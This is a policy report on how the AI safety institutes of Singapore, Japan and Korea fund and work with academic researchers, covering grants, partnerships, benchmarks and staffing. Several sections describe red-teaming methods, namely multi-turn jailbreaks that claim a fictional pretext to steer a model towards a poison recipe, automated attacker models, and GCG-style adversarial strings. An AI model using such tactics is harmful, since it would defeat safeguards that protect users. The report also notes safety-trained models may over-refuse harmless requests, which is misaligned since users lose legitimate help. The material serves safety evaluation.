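Both maximum awards include "30% indirect research costs", which are university overheads such as buildings, electricity and administration. The centre's summaries of the calls don't specify what the 30 per cent is a percentage of, so it is unclear how much of each award a team can spend on research.

The 30 per cent is probably a share of the direct costs, which are the team's own spending on salaries, equipment, travel and so on. For another public research fund, a grant agreement from Singapore's Institute for Adult Learning allows indirect costs of "up to 30% of eligible direct cost". If the centre does the same, a S$2 million award is 1.3 times the direct costs, so about S$1,538,000 goes to the research and S$462,000 to the university. If the centre instead meant 30 per cent of the whole award, the university would get S$600,000 and the research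 S$1.4 million.

Suppose a team employs four researchers for three years at S$100,000 a year each, including the employer's contributions. Their salaries come to S$1.2 million. That leaves about S$338,000 for computing, equipment and travel on the first reading, and S$200,000 on the second. The non-salary budget is therefore about S$138,000, or more than a third, smaller on the second reading.

Even on the less generous reading, the maximum award is large by Canadian standards. It would provide about S$467,000 a year for the research itself, while a Catalyst Project of March 2026 gets at most C$70,000 a year, and the two currencies are fairly close in value. An innovation award is smaller in total but covers only one year. If overheads are 30 per cent of direct costs, its maximum of S$1 million would leave about S$769,000 for research.

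### What the money has paid for

The Digital Trust Centre's *Grant Calls* lists 17 projects, nine in one group and eight in another. The first group appears to come from the research call and the second from the innovation call, since the seventh project in the second group has the grant number DTC-IGC-07, and IGC fits "innovation grant call". Many of the projects have little to do with AI safety. One team is building a system to monitor incidents in preschools without identifying anyone, and another wants to help shipping companies predict fuel consumption together without pooling their data.

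The safety institute lists six of the nine research projects as relevant to its work, according to the Digital Trust Centre. One of them, at NTU, is about diffusion models, which create pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The team aims to evaluate, detect and reduce the risks of these models, including unfair and toxic output. The institute classes the project as red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. For example, a red team might look for innocent-sounding requests that make an image generator produce violent pictures.

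Another NTU project, on verifiable computation, is less closely connected to safety. This technique lets a computer attach a proof to its answer, so that a customer can check the calculation without repeating it. The institute lists the project under improving language models. In principle, such a proof could show that a company is running the same model that an inspector approved, which would help outside testers. But the technique has many uses outside AI, and the project's title doesn't mention AI.

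Two of the eight innovation projects have AI safety or the safeguarding of large models in their titles. SMU leads one of the two, on "causality-aided" safeguards. In causal analysis, a researcher changes one part of a model while holding the rest fixed, then checks whether a harmful answer disappears. This can identify what produces the harmful answer, while an output filter only hides it.

NUS leads the other, which combines evaluation by several parties with a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can quietly rewrite. If developers and independent testers both entered their results in such a record, a developer could not later delete a bad score. The record would not improve the tests, so a weak test would still produce a misleading score.

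The NUS grant has contributed to at least one paper, on a subject not closely related to AI safety. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) credits the grant with supporting Hanzhang Qin, one of the researchers. Robust optimisation means finding a plan that works for every value an uncertain quantity might take. Suppose a firm has S$120 to spend on parts that it expects to cost between S$8 and S$12 each. There are infinitely many possible prices, but the firm needs to consider only the highest, so it can safely order ten parts. Larger problems are much harder to simplify in this way, and the paper is about using a language model with an added memory to do it automatically.

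Making a language model better at planning under uncertainty doesn't test whether the model is dangerous, though it may be useful. Qin also had two grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, so the Singaporean money paid for only part of the work. The paper's acknowledgements name the "Trust Tech Funding Initiative" but not the safety institute, so searching for the institute's name would miss this paper and probably others it has supported.

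The centre's list of awards gives no amounts, so it can't be used to calculate what the centre has spent on AI safety. The upper limit for the grants is S$14 million, or 28 per cent of the S$50 million, if six research projects each received the maximum of S$2 million and two innovation projects each received the maximum of S$1 million. The true figure is probably lower, because not every team will have received the maximum and some of the projects are only loosely connected to safety. There is no comparable way to estimate a minimum.

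That limit doesn't cover the centre's own safety work, such as the tests it runs with other countries' institutes, and the centre publishes no separate budget for this work. The centre planned to announce the research awards in November 2023, about six months before it became the safety institute. If it kept to that timetable, up to S$12 million of the S$14 million went to projects that it had chosen for other reasons and later described as relevant to AI safety.

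Singapore also funds safety research that doesn't go through the centre. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) tested the safety of language models in Singapore's "low-resource" languages, those with relatively little text for training models. The topic is close to one of the institute's two main subjects, but a national programme for language models and the education ministry funded it. The S$50 million is therefore only part of Singapore's spending on AI safety research. The country also takes part in a joint call with Korea for research on deepfakes.

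### Whether the host university has an advantage

Other universities have reason to worry about how the centre chooses projects, because NTU houses it and employs its director, and NTU's own researchers can apply for its grants. The list of awards shows how many projects each institution leads. The last column counts the six research projects that the institute considers relevant and the two innovation projects on safety.

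| Lead institution | Research call | Innovation call | Total | Related to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A*STAR | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| NTU | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| NUS | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| SMU | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 17 | 8 |

There is little sign of favouritism towards NTU in these numbers. It leads five of the 17 projects, fewer than A*STAR and only one more than NUS. An even split among the four institutions would have given each just over four. NTU leads the most safety-related projects, but only by one, which is too small a margin to mean much.

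NTU could still have an advantage that the counts don't show. If its teams submitted five proposals and won every time, while NUS submitted 20 and won four times, the table would look the same. The centre publishes neither the number of applications nor the size of each award. It also lists only the lead institutions, so the counts leave out projects in which a university is only a partner.

NTU probably has a larger advantage outside the two calls than in them. Even if all 17 teams received the maximum, the awards would total S$26 million, leaving at least S$24 million for the centre's staff, engineers, sandboxes and training. Part of that money supports people at NTU. The Digital Trust Centre quotes three doctoral students who held its scholarships, all of whom studied at NTU. The centre also aims to train 100 researchers and developers, and students at the host university are better placed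 than others to benefit.

In return, Singapore gets an institute with working researchers and students on its staff. A professor at the centre can turn a problem from a government test into a research project without first applying to an outside charity, and students can learn testing by doing it. Canada keeps more distance between the government and the researchers it funds, though the overlap between CIFAR's council and its first winners raised a similar worry. Singapore could easily reduce the suspicion by publishing the number of applications from each institution and the names of the judges.

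### Company partnerships and access to models

The centre lists two joint NTU laboratories among its main partnerships. NTU and Mastercard announced one in December 2022, intended to train cybersecurity staff and choose research projects in cybersecurity and digital trust (Digital Trust Centre, *Growing the regional cybersecurity ecosystem with Mastercard*, 2022). The other is with Ant International, a payments company that has a five-year agreement with NTU for research on privacy technologies. These include zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else, such as their date of birth.

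Neither partnership appears to give researchers access to AI models. The Mastercard announcement is about training and cybersecurity. The Ant laboratory plans to work on language models that protect users' privacy, but the centre doesn't mention any models that the company would share with researchers. Both partners may be able to offer experience of fraud and security in real payment systems, which academics can't easily get.

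IMDA's agreement with Microsoft is closer to what safety researchers need. Their memorandum, signed on 12 June 2026, covers joint research, information sharing and a policy for "trusted access" to the most advanced models (Malay Mail, 2026). The research will include AI agents and safety tests in several languages. According to TechNode Global, IMDA, the institute and Microsoft will also explore how governments and infrastructure operators could access such models for testing, and write a white paper on this.

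The white paper will consider what government agencies and infrastructure operators need and what model providers can offer. The published plans don't mention universities as possible users. The partners may pass some findings to "relevant ecosystem partners where appropriate", which could include academics, but findings about a model wouldn't give them access to it. Researchers at the centre might benefit because they work for the institute, which would give them an advantage over colleagues at NUS or SMU.

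Another drawback of joint research with a developer is that Microsoft will help develop tests that others may later use to judge its products. The company knows a great deal about how AI systems fail, so its help may improve the tests, but researchers who have no agreement with Microsoft should be able to check the tests.

One agreement does mention researchers, but it isn't meant for safety testing. The digital ministry and Google plan to help public agencies and researchers use advanced models, starting with health and life sciences, according to *Singapore and Google partner to accelerate AI for good*, from the government's Economic Development Board. This may give a medical researcher access to a powerful model. A researcher testing that model's safety would also need permission to attack it, and possibly to switch off its filters.

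### When the grant ends

The Digital Trust Centre says the S$50 million grant ends on 30 September 2027. The innovation projects were due to finish around February 2026, if they started on time, and the longest research projects around December 2026. To finish within the grant period, a new three-year project would have had to start by October 2024 and a new one-year project by October 2026. The centre therefore can't repeat either call on the same terms without an extension or new money.

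The centre describes the grant without mentioning any funding to follow it. IMDA and NRF could renew the grant or pay for the safety institute separately from the research on privacy and identity. A separate budget would at least show how much Singapore spends on its institute. Until IMDA and NRF decide, academics in Singapore have less certainty than those in Canada, where CIFAR's agreement with the government runs for another 18 months, to March 2029.

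## Japan: agreements with public research institutes

Japan's AI Safety Institute pays for little of the academic research it uses. It has an agreement with five public bodies, four of which are research institutes. Other parts of government fund most of the work these bodies contribute. University researchers outside these bodies can take part in some of the work, usually as volunteers.

### Where academics fit in

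A council of ministries, led by the Cabinet Office, reviews government policy on AI safety. A steering committee chaired by the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, then assesses project plans, according to the institute (J-AISI, 2026). The secretariat in IPA does the daily work. Subcommittees, working groups and partnership projects each deal with a particular subject.

Four of the five public organisations in this structure are research institutes: the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and RIKEN, which works across the natural sciences. The fifth, IPA, is both host and member. None of the five is a university.

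Academics therefore take part through individual projects. A scientist at RIKEN can work on a project that RIKEN has registered with the institute, while a university professor needs a research contract, an invitation or a place in a volunteer group.

### What members sign

The J-AISI Partnership took effect on 6 August 2024. J-AISI's partnership agreement, *日本ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュートパートナーシップ協定*, sets out the terms. IPA is the founder and holds the legal rights and duties arising from the secretariat's work, so a body that joins has its legal relationship with IPA.

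To join, a body must already do work that helps the partnership, accept the agreement and have a recommendation from a ministry. It can apply at any time and can register a single department's work. Members pay no membership fee and can leave by giving notice and a reason.

The secretariat and the new member then discuss which of the member's activities they could pursue together. Once they agree and the steering committee has considered the proposal, the secretariat registers the activity as a partnership project. A project may involve joint research, advising the institute or sharing information about the member's safety work. Members take on only what they agree to for each project, so joining does not oblige a laboratory to change its research.

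In return, members can use the partnership's name and logo and ask the secretariat to help publicise their projects. Their staff can be appointed "research members" or "survey members" of the partnership, who are expected to help the institute with its work. The agreement does not provide members or researchers with payment, computing power or access to AI models. Canada's agreement with CIFAR, by contrast, exists mainly to transfer C$27 million.

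The ownership terms are good for academics. Each member keeps the intellectual property from its own research, and all members and the secretariat share the copyright in anything the secretariat produces for the partnership. The confidentiality terms are stricter, because members may not disclose secrets they learn through the partnership. For example, a RIKEN scientist who learned of an unfixed flaw in a company's model this way would not be free to publish it. The parties sign separate contracts where they need more protection.

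### Twenty initiatives, mostly older than the partnership

In September 2025, J-AISI (2025) published a list of 20 initiatives with the date on which each joined the partnership.

| Member | Initiatives | Main subjects | Registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIST | 3 | Guidelines and standards, evaluation tools, tests for particular industries | August 2024 |
| NICT | 4 | Training on separately held data, fact-checking, Japanese text for training models, international work | August 2024 |
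| NII | 6 | Safety test data, human and automated evaluation, open Japanese models, misinformation, red-teaming | Five in August 2024, one in June 2025 |
| RIKEN | 4 | Fair decisions, reliable machine learning, attacks on AI, governance of AI in science | September 2024 |
| IPA | 3 | Data quality, digital skills, security trends | August 2024 |

Some of these are only loosely related to AI safety. One of IPA's entries includes a website for finding courses in digital skills, with 738 items. Others are more relevant. NICT is building a tool that breaks a language model's text into small claims, writes a question about each and looks for answers on the web. Its researchers tested the tool by looking for historical mistakes in a model's plot for an imaginary film about Motoori Norinaga, an Edo-period scholar.

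RIKEN has studied whether an AI system can teach people to make fairer decisions. Several participants doubted that the system itself was fair, but using it still led participants to reconsider their biases and change how they made decisions.

The partnership is unlikely to have caused much of this work. Members registered 19 of the 20 initiatives within two months of the agreement taking effect, too soon to have designed and funded many new projects. NICT has been collecting web text since 2008, and RIKEN's entries cite papers from 2022 and 2023. According to *AIセーフティに関する取り組み* (大岩, 2026), AIST began working on the quality of AI systems in about 2015 and published its first guideline in 2020.

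The automated red-teaming project of June 2025 is the most likely to be new work, because it is the only entry that lists the institute itself as a joint participant. Even this project might have happened without the agreement, since the two organisations had a close link through Satoshi Sekine, a deputy director of the institute who also works at NII's centre for large language models.

The partnership could still make existing research more useful, for example by telling the people who design government tests about a data set. But the list of members' activities does not show which projects changed because of the institute.

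### NII's safety questions

NII's AnswerCarefully data set consists of 1,800 questions in Japanese, each with a safe reference answer, all written by people. Developers can use 1,464 of the pairs to train a model and the other 336 to test it.

One question is about how to torture somebody, and the reference answer is a refusal to help hurt people. Other questions cover problems particular to Japan that a translated American test would probably miss, such as the "ore-ore" ("it's me") scam, in which a caller poses as a relative who urgently needs money. The reference answers are meant to be helpful as well as harmless, so a model that refuses everything would not match them.

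NII sorts the questions into five broad areas of risk, 21 narrower types and 56 specific harms, with an average of only six questions per specific harm. One more wrong answer therefore lowers a model's score for that harm by 17 percentage points. The data set can give a fair picture of a model's overall safety, but it is too small to show reliably that a model handles, say, fraud worse than violence.

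NII used the 183 test questions in the first version of the data set for an automated evaluation of open models that work in Japanese. Alibaba's Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-3 did well, and NII's own LLM-jp did better than the other Japanese models. The label on LLM-jp's result, "AnswerCarefully x 16", suggests that NII had trained it on 16 copies of the training questions. Such training is a legitimate way to make a model safer, but it also gives the model practice at the kind of question in the test. LLM-jp's lead over the other Japanese models may overstate how much safer it is with unfamiliar kinds of question.

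### Checking the automated scores by hand

NII acknowledges that automated evaluation is imperfect. For example, an automated judge may accept an answer that opens with a warning but then gives the dangerous instructions. To find out how often human and automated judgements differ, NII had people evaluate 12 open and closed systems on the same 183 questions.

Three experienced evaluators rated each answer, and NII had any answers they disagreed on evaluated again. If every system answered every question, there were 2,196 answers and 6,588 ratings before any repeats. This is far more work than an automated test, and few university groups could do it for each new model.

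Three evaluators are more reliable than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each misjudges 10 per cent of answers, independently of the others. The chance that at least two misjudge the same answer is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent. Real evaluators make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. An expert in chemistry might notice a dangerous instruction that all three missed.

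The number of questions also limits the precision. If a system acceptably answers 80 per cent of 183 questions, the 95 per cent margin of error is about six percentage points either way. With the second version's 336 questions, it would be about four. Small differences between two good systems could easily be due to chance.

The 2025 list describes the experiment's design but not its results. NII planned to publish its analysis of the human evaluation during the 2025 financial year. The most useful result for other researchers would be how often people and the automated judge disagree, because they could use it to decide how far to trust the cheaper, automated method.

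### Red-teaming over several turns

AnswerCarefully tests a model with one question at a time, but a person seeking dangerous help can send several messages. They might begin with an innocent question about chemistry, claim to be writing a novel and then steer the conversation towards a recipe for poison. NII and the institute aim to automate attacks of this kind in their joint project.

In the planned method, one language model acts as the attacker. The researchers would first identify which tactics work for human red-teamers, then have the attacking model reason about its next move before writing a message. After each reply, the model would choose another tactic and continue.

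Longer conversations can reveal failures that a single question misses. If a model had an independent 5 per cent chance of giving a harmful answer at each turn, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten turns would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. In a real conversation the turns are not independent, since a good attacker learns from each refusal and the model may become more likely to refuse.

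By June 2025 the team had finished surveying existing methods, looking closely at GOAT, an automated attacker that writes in ordinary language and needs only the target model's replies. GCG, an older method, adds strings of meaningless characters to a request and needs access to the model's internals. GOAT suits academics better because they can use it on a closed model through a paid account. The 2025 list gives no success rates for the new method, so there is no evidence yet that it works better than GOAT.

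### Who pays for the research

The best-documented funding for partnership members' safety work comes through the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a government research funder. Under METI's *AIセーフティ強化に関する研究開発構想* (2025), the Cabinet Office transfers money to METI, which passes it to NEDO. NEDO pays a lead organisation, which can pay universities, public laboratories and companies as subcontractors. The money does not pass through the safety institute, although METI planned the project to support the national effort that the institute represents.

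Researchers had little time to respond to the call for proposals. Chiba University's *AIセーフティ強化に関する研究開発(2025年度)* (2025), a notice to the university's researchers, is dated 17 February 2025 and gives 17 March as the deadline. Anyone interested had to tell the research office by 3 March, which left two weeks to find partners and outline a project.

AIST and two companies, Citadel AI and Corpy, won the contract, according to NEDO's *「ＡＩの安全性確保に関する研究開発・検証等の推進事業／AI セーフティ強化に関する研究開発」実施予定先一覧*. The work ran for eleven months, from 23 April 2025 to 31 March 2026 (AIST's *NEDO Consignment Business*). That is enough time to test a tool or draft a guideline, but not to complete a doctoral thesis.

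METI wanted three things from the project: methods for evaluating data, models and whole systems; tests for AI in daily life, including trials on five products or services; and guidelines and international standards. These closely match the three initiatives that AIST had registered with the partnership in August 2024, five months before METI's plan. The partnership may have helped AIST prepare, but NEDO paid for the project.

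One result is AIST's *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026), a guideline for AI that combines several kinds of data, such as text and images. AIST dated it 30 March 2026, the day before the contract ended, and credits NEDO with commissioning the work. A committee with members from companies and universities helped to write it. The project's guidelines and evaluation protocols, publicly announced on 28 May, give businesses basic procedures for identifying risks and choosing countermeasures, according to Washinmura's repost of the announcement, *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026).

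NEDO had also commissioned AIST's earlier guideline on machine learning, according to AIST's *AI品質マネジメント講座 第7期のご案内* (2026). NEDO reports that the money came from a five-year programme with a total budget of 13.85 billion yen. The programme covered many kinds of AI, and evaluation was only one item, so the total does not show how much Japan spent on safety. METI's plan gives no sum for the newer project.

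### Ways in for other university researchers

The easiest way to take part is through JAI-Trust, a project to build safety benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. It grew out of a symposium that NII's language model centre held in summer 2025. Satoshi Sekine, who leads the project, reports in *JAI-Trust* (関根, 2026) that about 60 people attended the first meeting that autumn, and that by 18 May 2026 the online group for active members had 122 members from companies, universities and government.

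Ten subgroups work on subjects such as bias, leaks of private information, robots and "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Takahashi of Kagoshima University leads the subgroup on the testing platform. Participants are mostly volunteers, and the budget pays for computing, data and tools. A professor with a secure salary can more easily afford to join than a postdoctoral researcher who needs funding for the next year.

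NII supplied most of the money in the first year. From April 2026 the institute was to take over the budget, according to slides by Sekine that AIST (2025) published. This would be an exception to the general pattern, because the institute's own money would support a project open to academics from any university. The slides do not give an amount.

Sekine argues that no single organisation should define safety for everyone, and that it is difficult or even dishonest for developers to grade their own models. A test that many developers and researchers have agreed on should be harder to dismiss. But many of the volunteers work for companies with an interest in the results, and company employees lead at least half of the subgroups. A broad membership reduces the risk that one firm will shape the test to suit itself, but it does less to ensure that the test covers weaknesses all the firms would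 prefer not to measure.

The project plans to publish its training data and keep the evaluation data secret inside its platform. That would stop developers from training on the test questions, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the questions are good. This matters because the institute's director, Murakami (2026), says in *AISIの活動紹介* that the institute intends to base its own testing on the benchmark. Academics who help write the questions could therefore influence government tests for years.

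A university with relevant research and a ministry's recommendation could also join the partnership directly, because the agreement does not restrict membership to public laboratories. No university was a member in July 2026. The partnership offers no money, so the main benefits would be a formal role and closer contact with the institute.

The Japan AI Safety Institute has also worked directly with Kyoto University on how the law should deal with new technologies. They studied the European Union's AI Act and asked whether conformity assessment, in which an assessor checks a product against set requirements, can provide evidence that a law is working. In November 2024, teams from Kyoto University and the University of Tokyo took part in a red-teaming event in Singapore, according to the institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025).

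### What NII's open models make possible

Academics outside these projects can still use NII's models. NII leads a project with other organisations to develop "fully open" Japanese language models. The term usually means the developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. The partnership's list does not give the licence terms, so researchers need to check them for each model.

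Researchers can change one part of a fully open model's training and measure the effect, whereas they can count how often a closed model refuses dangerous requests but can only guess why. For example, a team could train three versions of the same open model, one without AnswerCarefully, one with a single copy of it and one with 16 copies. If the third refused more dangerous requests than the second, the repetition would be the likely reason.

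The same experiment could show whether safety training had made the model less useful. A heavily trained model might, for example, refuse to explain how a scam works to a pensioner who wants to avoid one. NII planned to add "borderline" questions, which are safe but resemble unsafe ones, to AnswerCarefully in autumn 2025. Researchers could compare the three copies on those questions.

Researchers can also search published training data for test questions. If a model was trained on a question and its answer, it may respond well because it has memorized the answer. Users of a closed model cannot check this. They may also be unable to repeat an experiment once the developer withdraws the version they studied, whereas a university can keep a copy of an open model indefinitely.

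NICT also supplies companies and academics with Japanese text for training models. Its largest data set is 22.9 terabytes, but NICT has not removed discriminatory language from it. That is a drawback for anyone building a chatbot, though it could help researchers measure how such language affects a model.

The main weakness of this kind of research is that its results may not apply to the most capable closed models. A safeguard that works on LLM-jp could fail on a larger system trained differently, and only tests on that system would show whether it works there.

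### Staff, money and the institute's own complaints

The institute had about 30 staff in January 2025, including part-timers, and still had about 30 in March 2026. Both annual reports attribute the lack of growth to a shortage of AI specialists and the restrictions on civil servants' pay and conditions. The institute has brought in staff on secondment from companies, but it still competes with employers that can offer more.

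The institute's structure also causes problems. It calls itself a "virtual organisation" because its members remain part of separate bodies, each with its own rules for handling information. It also complains that its many layers of governance make it hard to act quickly. Academics could therefore wait a long time before a project can share data with several partners. In its 2026 report, the institute repeated these complaints from the year before almost word for word. The number of ministries and agencies involved had meanwhile grown from 10 to 12.

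Neither report gives a budget. The 8.8 billion yen supplementary budget is the largest sum connected with the institute, but no published breakdown shows a share for universities.

In December 2025 the prime minister told ministers to aim to expand the institute to 200 people, the size of Britain's, and to recruit from ministries, industry and academia. The national AI plan adopted four days later called for doubling the staff immediately. By May 2026 the institute was planning for about 60 people. Secondments to the new posts could give academics another way to work with the institute, though their universities would lose them as teachers and researchers during that time.

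The secretariat went from six teams in March 2026 to three by July, one of which is for evaluation and research. This fits the plan to do more testing in-house. More in-house testing could make the institute a more useful partner for academics, since it would have its own experiments to share, but it could also make the institute less dependent on them.

The institute has also expanded its contacts with developers. On 29 May 2026 it signed a memorandum with OpenAI to explore cooperation on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity (J-AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026)). The two sides agreed to exchange views and share good practice, but the institute's summary mentions neither access to models nor a role for universities. Three weeks later the government published a draft revision of the national AI plan that called for closer cooperation with developers and foreign agencies, partly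 because of the growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks (Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026)).

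## Korea: a consortium around a state laboratory

Korea's institute is part of ETRI, a state laboratory, which lists it on its organisation chart beside its AI computing and telecommunications departments. Universities work with the institute mainly through the AI Safety Consortium, whose members include professors and the developers of Korea's best-known AI models. The published descriptions of the consortium mention cooperation and information but no grants, so academics have to find research money elsewhere.

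### Why ETRI

Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, announced the plan in May 2024, during the week of the Seoul summit. In Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024), he speaks of public anxiety about AI and the need to tell good applications from bad ones. These concerns explain why Korea wanted an institute, but not why ETRI should host it.

Speed was probably one reason, since ETRI already had researchers, a payroll and a legal identity, while parliament did not pass the law that covers the institute until 26 December 2024, a month after the opening. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* described a plan for the institute to start with ten ETRI employees and staff on loan from other organisations, then hire about 20 more people after 2025. It would have its own offices in Pangyo, just south of Seoul, while ETRI's headquarters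 are in Daejeon.

ETRI also had money for salaries. Pay at state laboratories had been capped, but in 2024 the government let them spend their technology royalties on staff. ETRI had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years and gained more from the change than any other laboratory, according to Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. Its president, Bang Seung-chan, said this would help him recruit a leading expert as director. The candidates he named included Ha Jung-woo, who then ran an AI centre at Naver Cloud, part of the Korean internet company Naver.

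Myuhng-Joo Kim, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, became the institute's director. Choosing an academic avoided a conflict of interest, since a director from Naver might have had to oversee tests of his former employer's models.

ETRI's own research could still create a conflict of interest. In January 2026 Bang presented the laboratory's plans for the year, which included AI models for robots and agents that learn and develop on their own, according to ZDNet Korea's *배 부총리 "ETRI 미래 AGI 연구한다면, 더 높은 목표 설정해야"* (2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, who supervises both ETRI and the institute, asked whether ETRI should aim higher. If these projects succeed, the institute may have to evaluate systems built by its host, and having separate offices does little to resolve that conflict.

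### Staff and budget

When the institute opened, Asia Business Daily reported that it had eight people, all from ETRI, and planned to have 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually. The newspaper considered this too few people for international cooperation and thorough safety work. The UK institute had about 130 staff at the time and reportedly paid them up to 200 million won a year each.

The Korean institute seems to have reached its target within about 14 months. In January 2026, about 30 of its researchers attended a four-day meeting with American officials and scientists, according to Korea AISI's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). At that size, it was about as large as Japan's institute but less than a quarter of the size of the UK institute in 2024, so the early criticism of the target still applies.

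Applicants for jobs at the institute use ETRI's recruitment website, according to Korea AISI's *AISI Career*. The institute looks for people who have tested language models and for specialists in safety-critical software, nuclear systems and healthcare. Its three sections handle policy and international cooperation, evaluation, and research.

The institute expected much more money in 2026. Kim planned to spend it on testing capacity and on partnerships with groups such as Scale AI, an American AI company, according to *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025). Yoo doesn't give an amount, so we can't compare the increase with the C$50 million announced by Canada or the S$50 million announced by Singapore.

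### What the AI Basic Act adds

The AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, took effect in January 2026. Article 12 allows but does not require the science minister to operate an AI safety institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI and to maintain public trust.

Kim's 2025 slides quote the six tasks that the article gives the institute:

1. defining and analysing risks
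2. research on safety policy
3. research on evaluation criteria and methods
4. research on safety technology and standards
5. international exchange and cooperation
6. support for making AI systems safe under Article 32 of the same law

These tasks give the institute a secure role in research and standards, but they don't empower it to demand a model from a developer or require it to fund outside researchers. An academic who wants model access or funding has to rely on an agreement.

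The law's reporting rules also limit what researchers can learn from accidents. 하민회 (2026) points out in *AI속도 조절론과 한국의 선택* that developers must report incidents only for very large models, which leaves out most of the AI agents in use. The columnist wants the rules to cover agents, and also wants a voluntary system, like aviation's, for reporting near misses without fear of punishment. If researchers could see such reports, they could study failures that laboratory tests missed.

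### What the 24 members signed

On 27 November 2024, the day of the opening ceremony, 24 organisations signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute as their hub. They included the technology companies Naver, KT and Kakao, along with Seoul National University, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and Korea University, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024).

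The memorandum covers policy research, evaluation, and research and development. Members planned to build and test safety frameworks, study how Korea should respond to international rules, and cooperate on technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. Each company and university presented what it could contribute.

The Korea AI Safety Institute describes the consortium as a way to run small, in-depth projects with a few members at a time. It offers to share information on safety technology and policy, and to encourage members to cooperate on staff, technology and infrastructure. The infrastructure could include computing power, but the institute doesn't specify an amount or a way to apply. Its description also doesn't list working groups or current members, so the only firm figure for the consortium's size is its 24 original signatories.

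Members therefore give expertise and receive information, contacts and a chance to influence policy. The arrangement resembles Japan's partnership, except that the Korean consortium has included private developers from the start, whereas Japan's five member organisations are all public. As a result, a professor who finds a weakness in a Korean chatbot may already know the people who can fix it.

### Whether members get access to models

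Consortium membership alone doesn't appear to give universities access to closed models. Neither the newspaper accounts of the memorandum nor the institute's description of the consortium mentions model access, and there is no documented case of a member university obtaining a model through the consortium. A company may have made a private arrangement with a professor, but other members couldn't rely on it.

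Academics can get some Korean models without joining the consortium. Naver Cloud has released two HyperCLOVA X SEED models as open source, and the start-up Upstage has put its Solar Open 100B on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to ZDNet Korea's *'K-AI' 주도권 잡을 4개 정예팀은…정부, 첫 심사 발표 임박* (2026). Consortium access would matter more for models the companies keep closed, or for versions with the safety filters switched off.

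### The consortium's output so far

The clearest output that the institute credits partly to the consortium is a Korean translation of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI. The institute published it in March 2026, after the 2026 edition of the original had come out. The institute's own experts prepared the text and added examples of Korean law and technology from consortium members, according to Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026). The translation is useful to Korean readers, but it is a small contribution from a group that had existed for 15 months.

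In June 2026, two consortium members, KT and Korea University, released KSAFE-MM, a set of 14,135 items that test how AI models that handle both text and images respond to harmful or sensitive requests. For example, a user might upload a picture of a forged lease and ask how to make it more convincing, a request that would look harmless from the text alone. KT and Korea University used the set to test 12 models, including Google's Gemma and Naver's HyperCLOVA X, according to 서, in *KT, 한국형 AI 안전성 평가 기준 공개…전세사기·독도 이슈 반영*.

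One part of KSAFE-MM adapts risks found in every country to a Korean setting. The other covers Korean problems, such as the dispute with Japan over the Dokdo islets and fraud involving *jeonse*, rentals in which the tenant pays a very large deposit instead of monthly rent.

The team's software automates the whole process, from collecting sensitive topics to writing questions, making the images and then producing jailbreak versions. Experts used to choose the topics and make the questions and images, according to Asia Today's *KT, 한국사회에 맞는 AI 안정성 평가 기준 개발*. The researchers also tried the method in Japanese and suggest that it could produce tests for other cultures without experts from those countries.

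KSAFE-MM is large enough to make its overall scores precise. If a model handled 80 per cent of the items acceptably, and the items were a random sample of the risks, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points. For the 183 questions in NII's Japanese experiment, it was about six. But more items don't help if the software misunderstands the culture it is writing about, because it can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. People wrote all of NII's much smaller set. Korean experts could check KSAFE-MM for such mistakes by reviewing a random sample and reporting how many items they reject.

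Neither 서 nor Asia Today reports the models' scores, and neither credits the consortium or the institute. KT and Korea University may have met through the consortium or worked together independently. Their test of HyperCLOVA X doesn't show that membership gave them special access, since Naver has released some of its models openly.

Other researchers can download the data set and the paper. If the consortium did help the two partners, that may be its most practical value, because a company with engineers and a university with independent researchers can build a larger test together than either could easily build alone.

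### The risk map and its American partner

The institute's own main research project is a map of AI risks. A first chart in Kim's slides classifies the cause of a harm in three ways. One is by who or what acted: an ordinary person, a malicious person, AI used as a tool, or AI acting on its own. The others are by whether the problem arose in design, development, release or use, and by whether the gap that allowed it was in policy, society, technology or industry. If the final map keeps these categories, there will be 64 possible combinations.

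A second chart sorts consequences into harm to people's finances, thinking, rights and bodies, and links each risk to the part of government that should respond. If a criminal cloned a voice to trick somebody into sending money, the first chart would show a malicious person in the use stage, perhaps exploiting a gap in telephone security. The second would show financial harm and the responsible ministry.

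The map is useful because it links a cause to someone who can act on it. It can't show which of the 64 combinations are common or severe, because that requires data on incidents and tests. Academics could supply some of that data, and the consortium would be well suited to collecting it.

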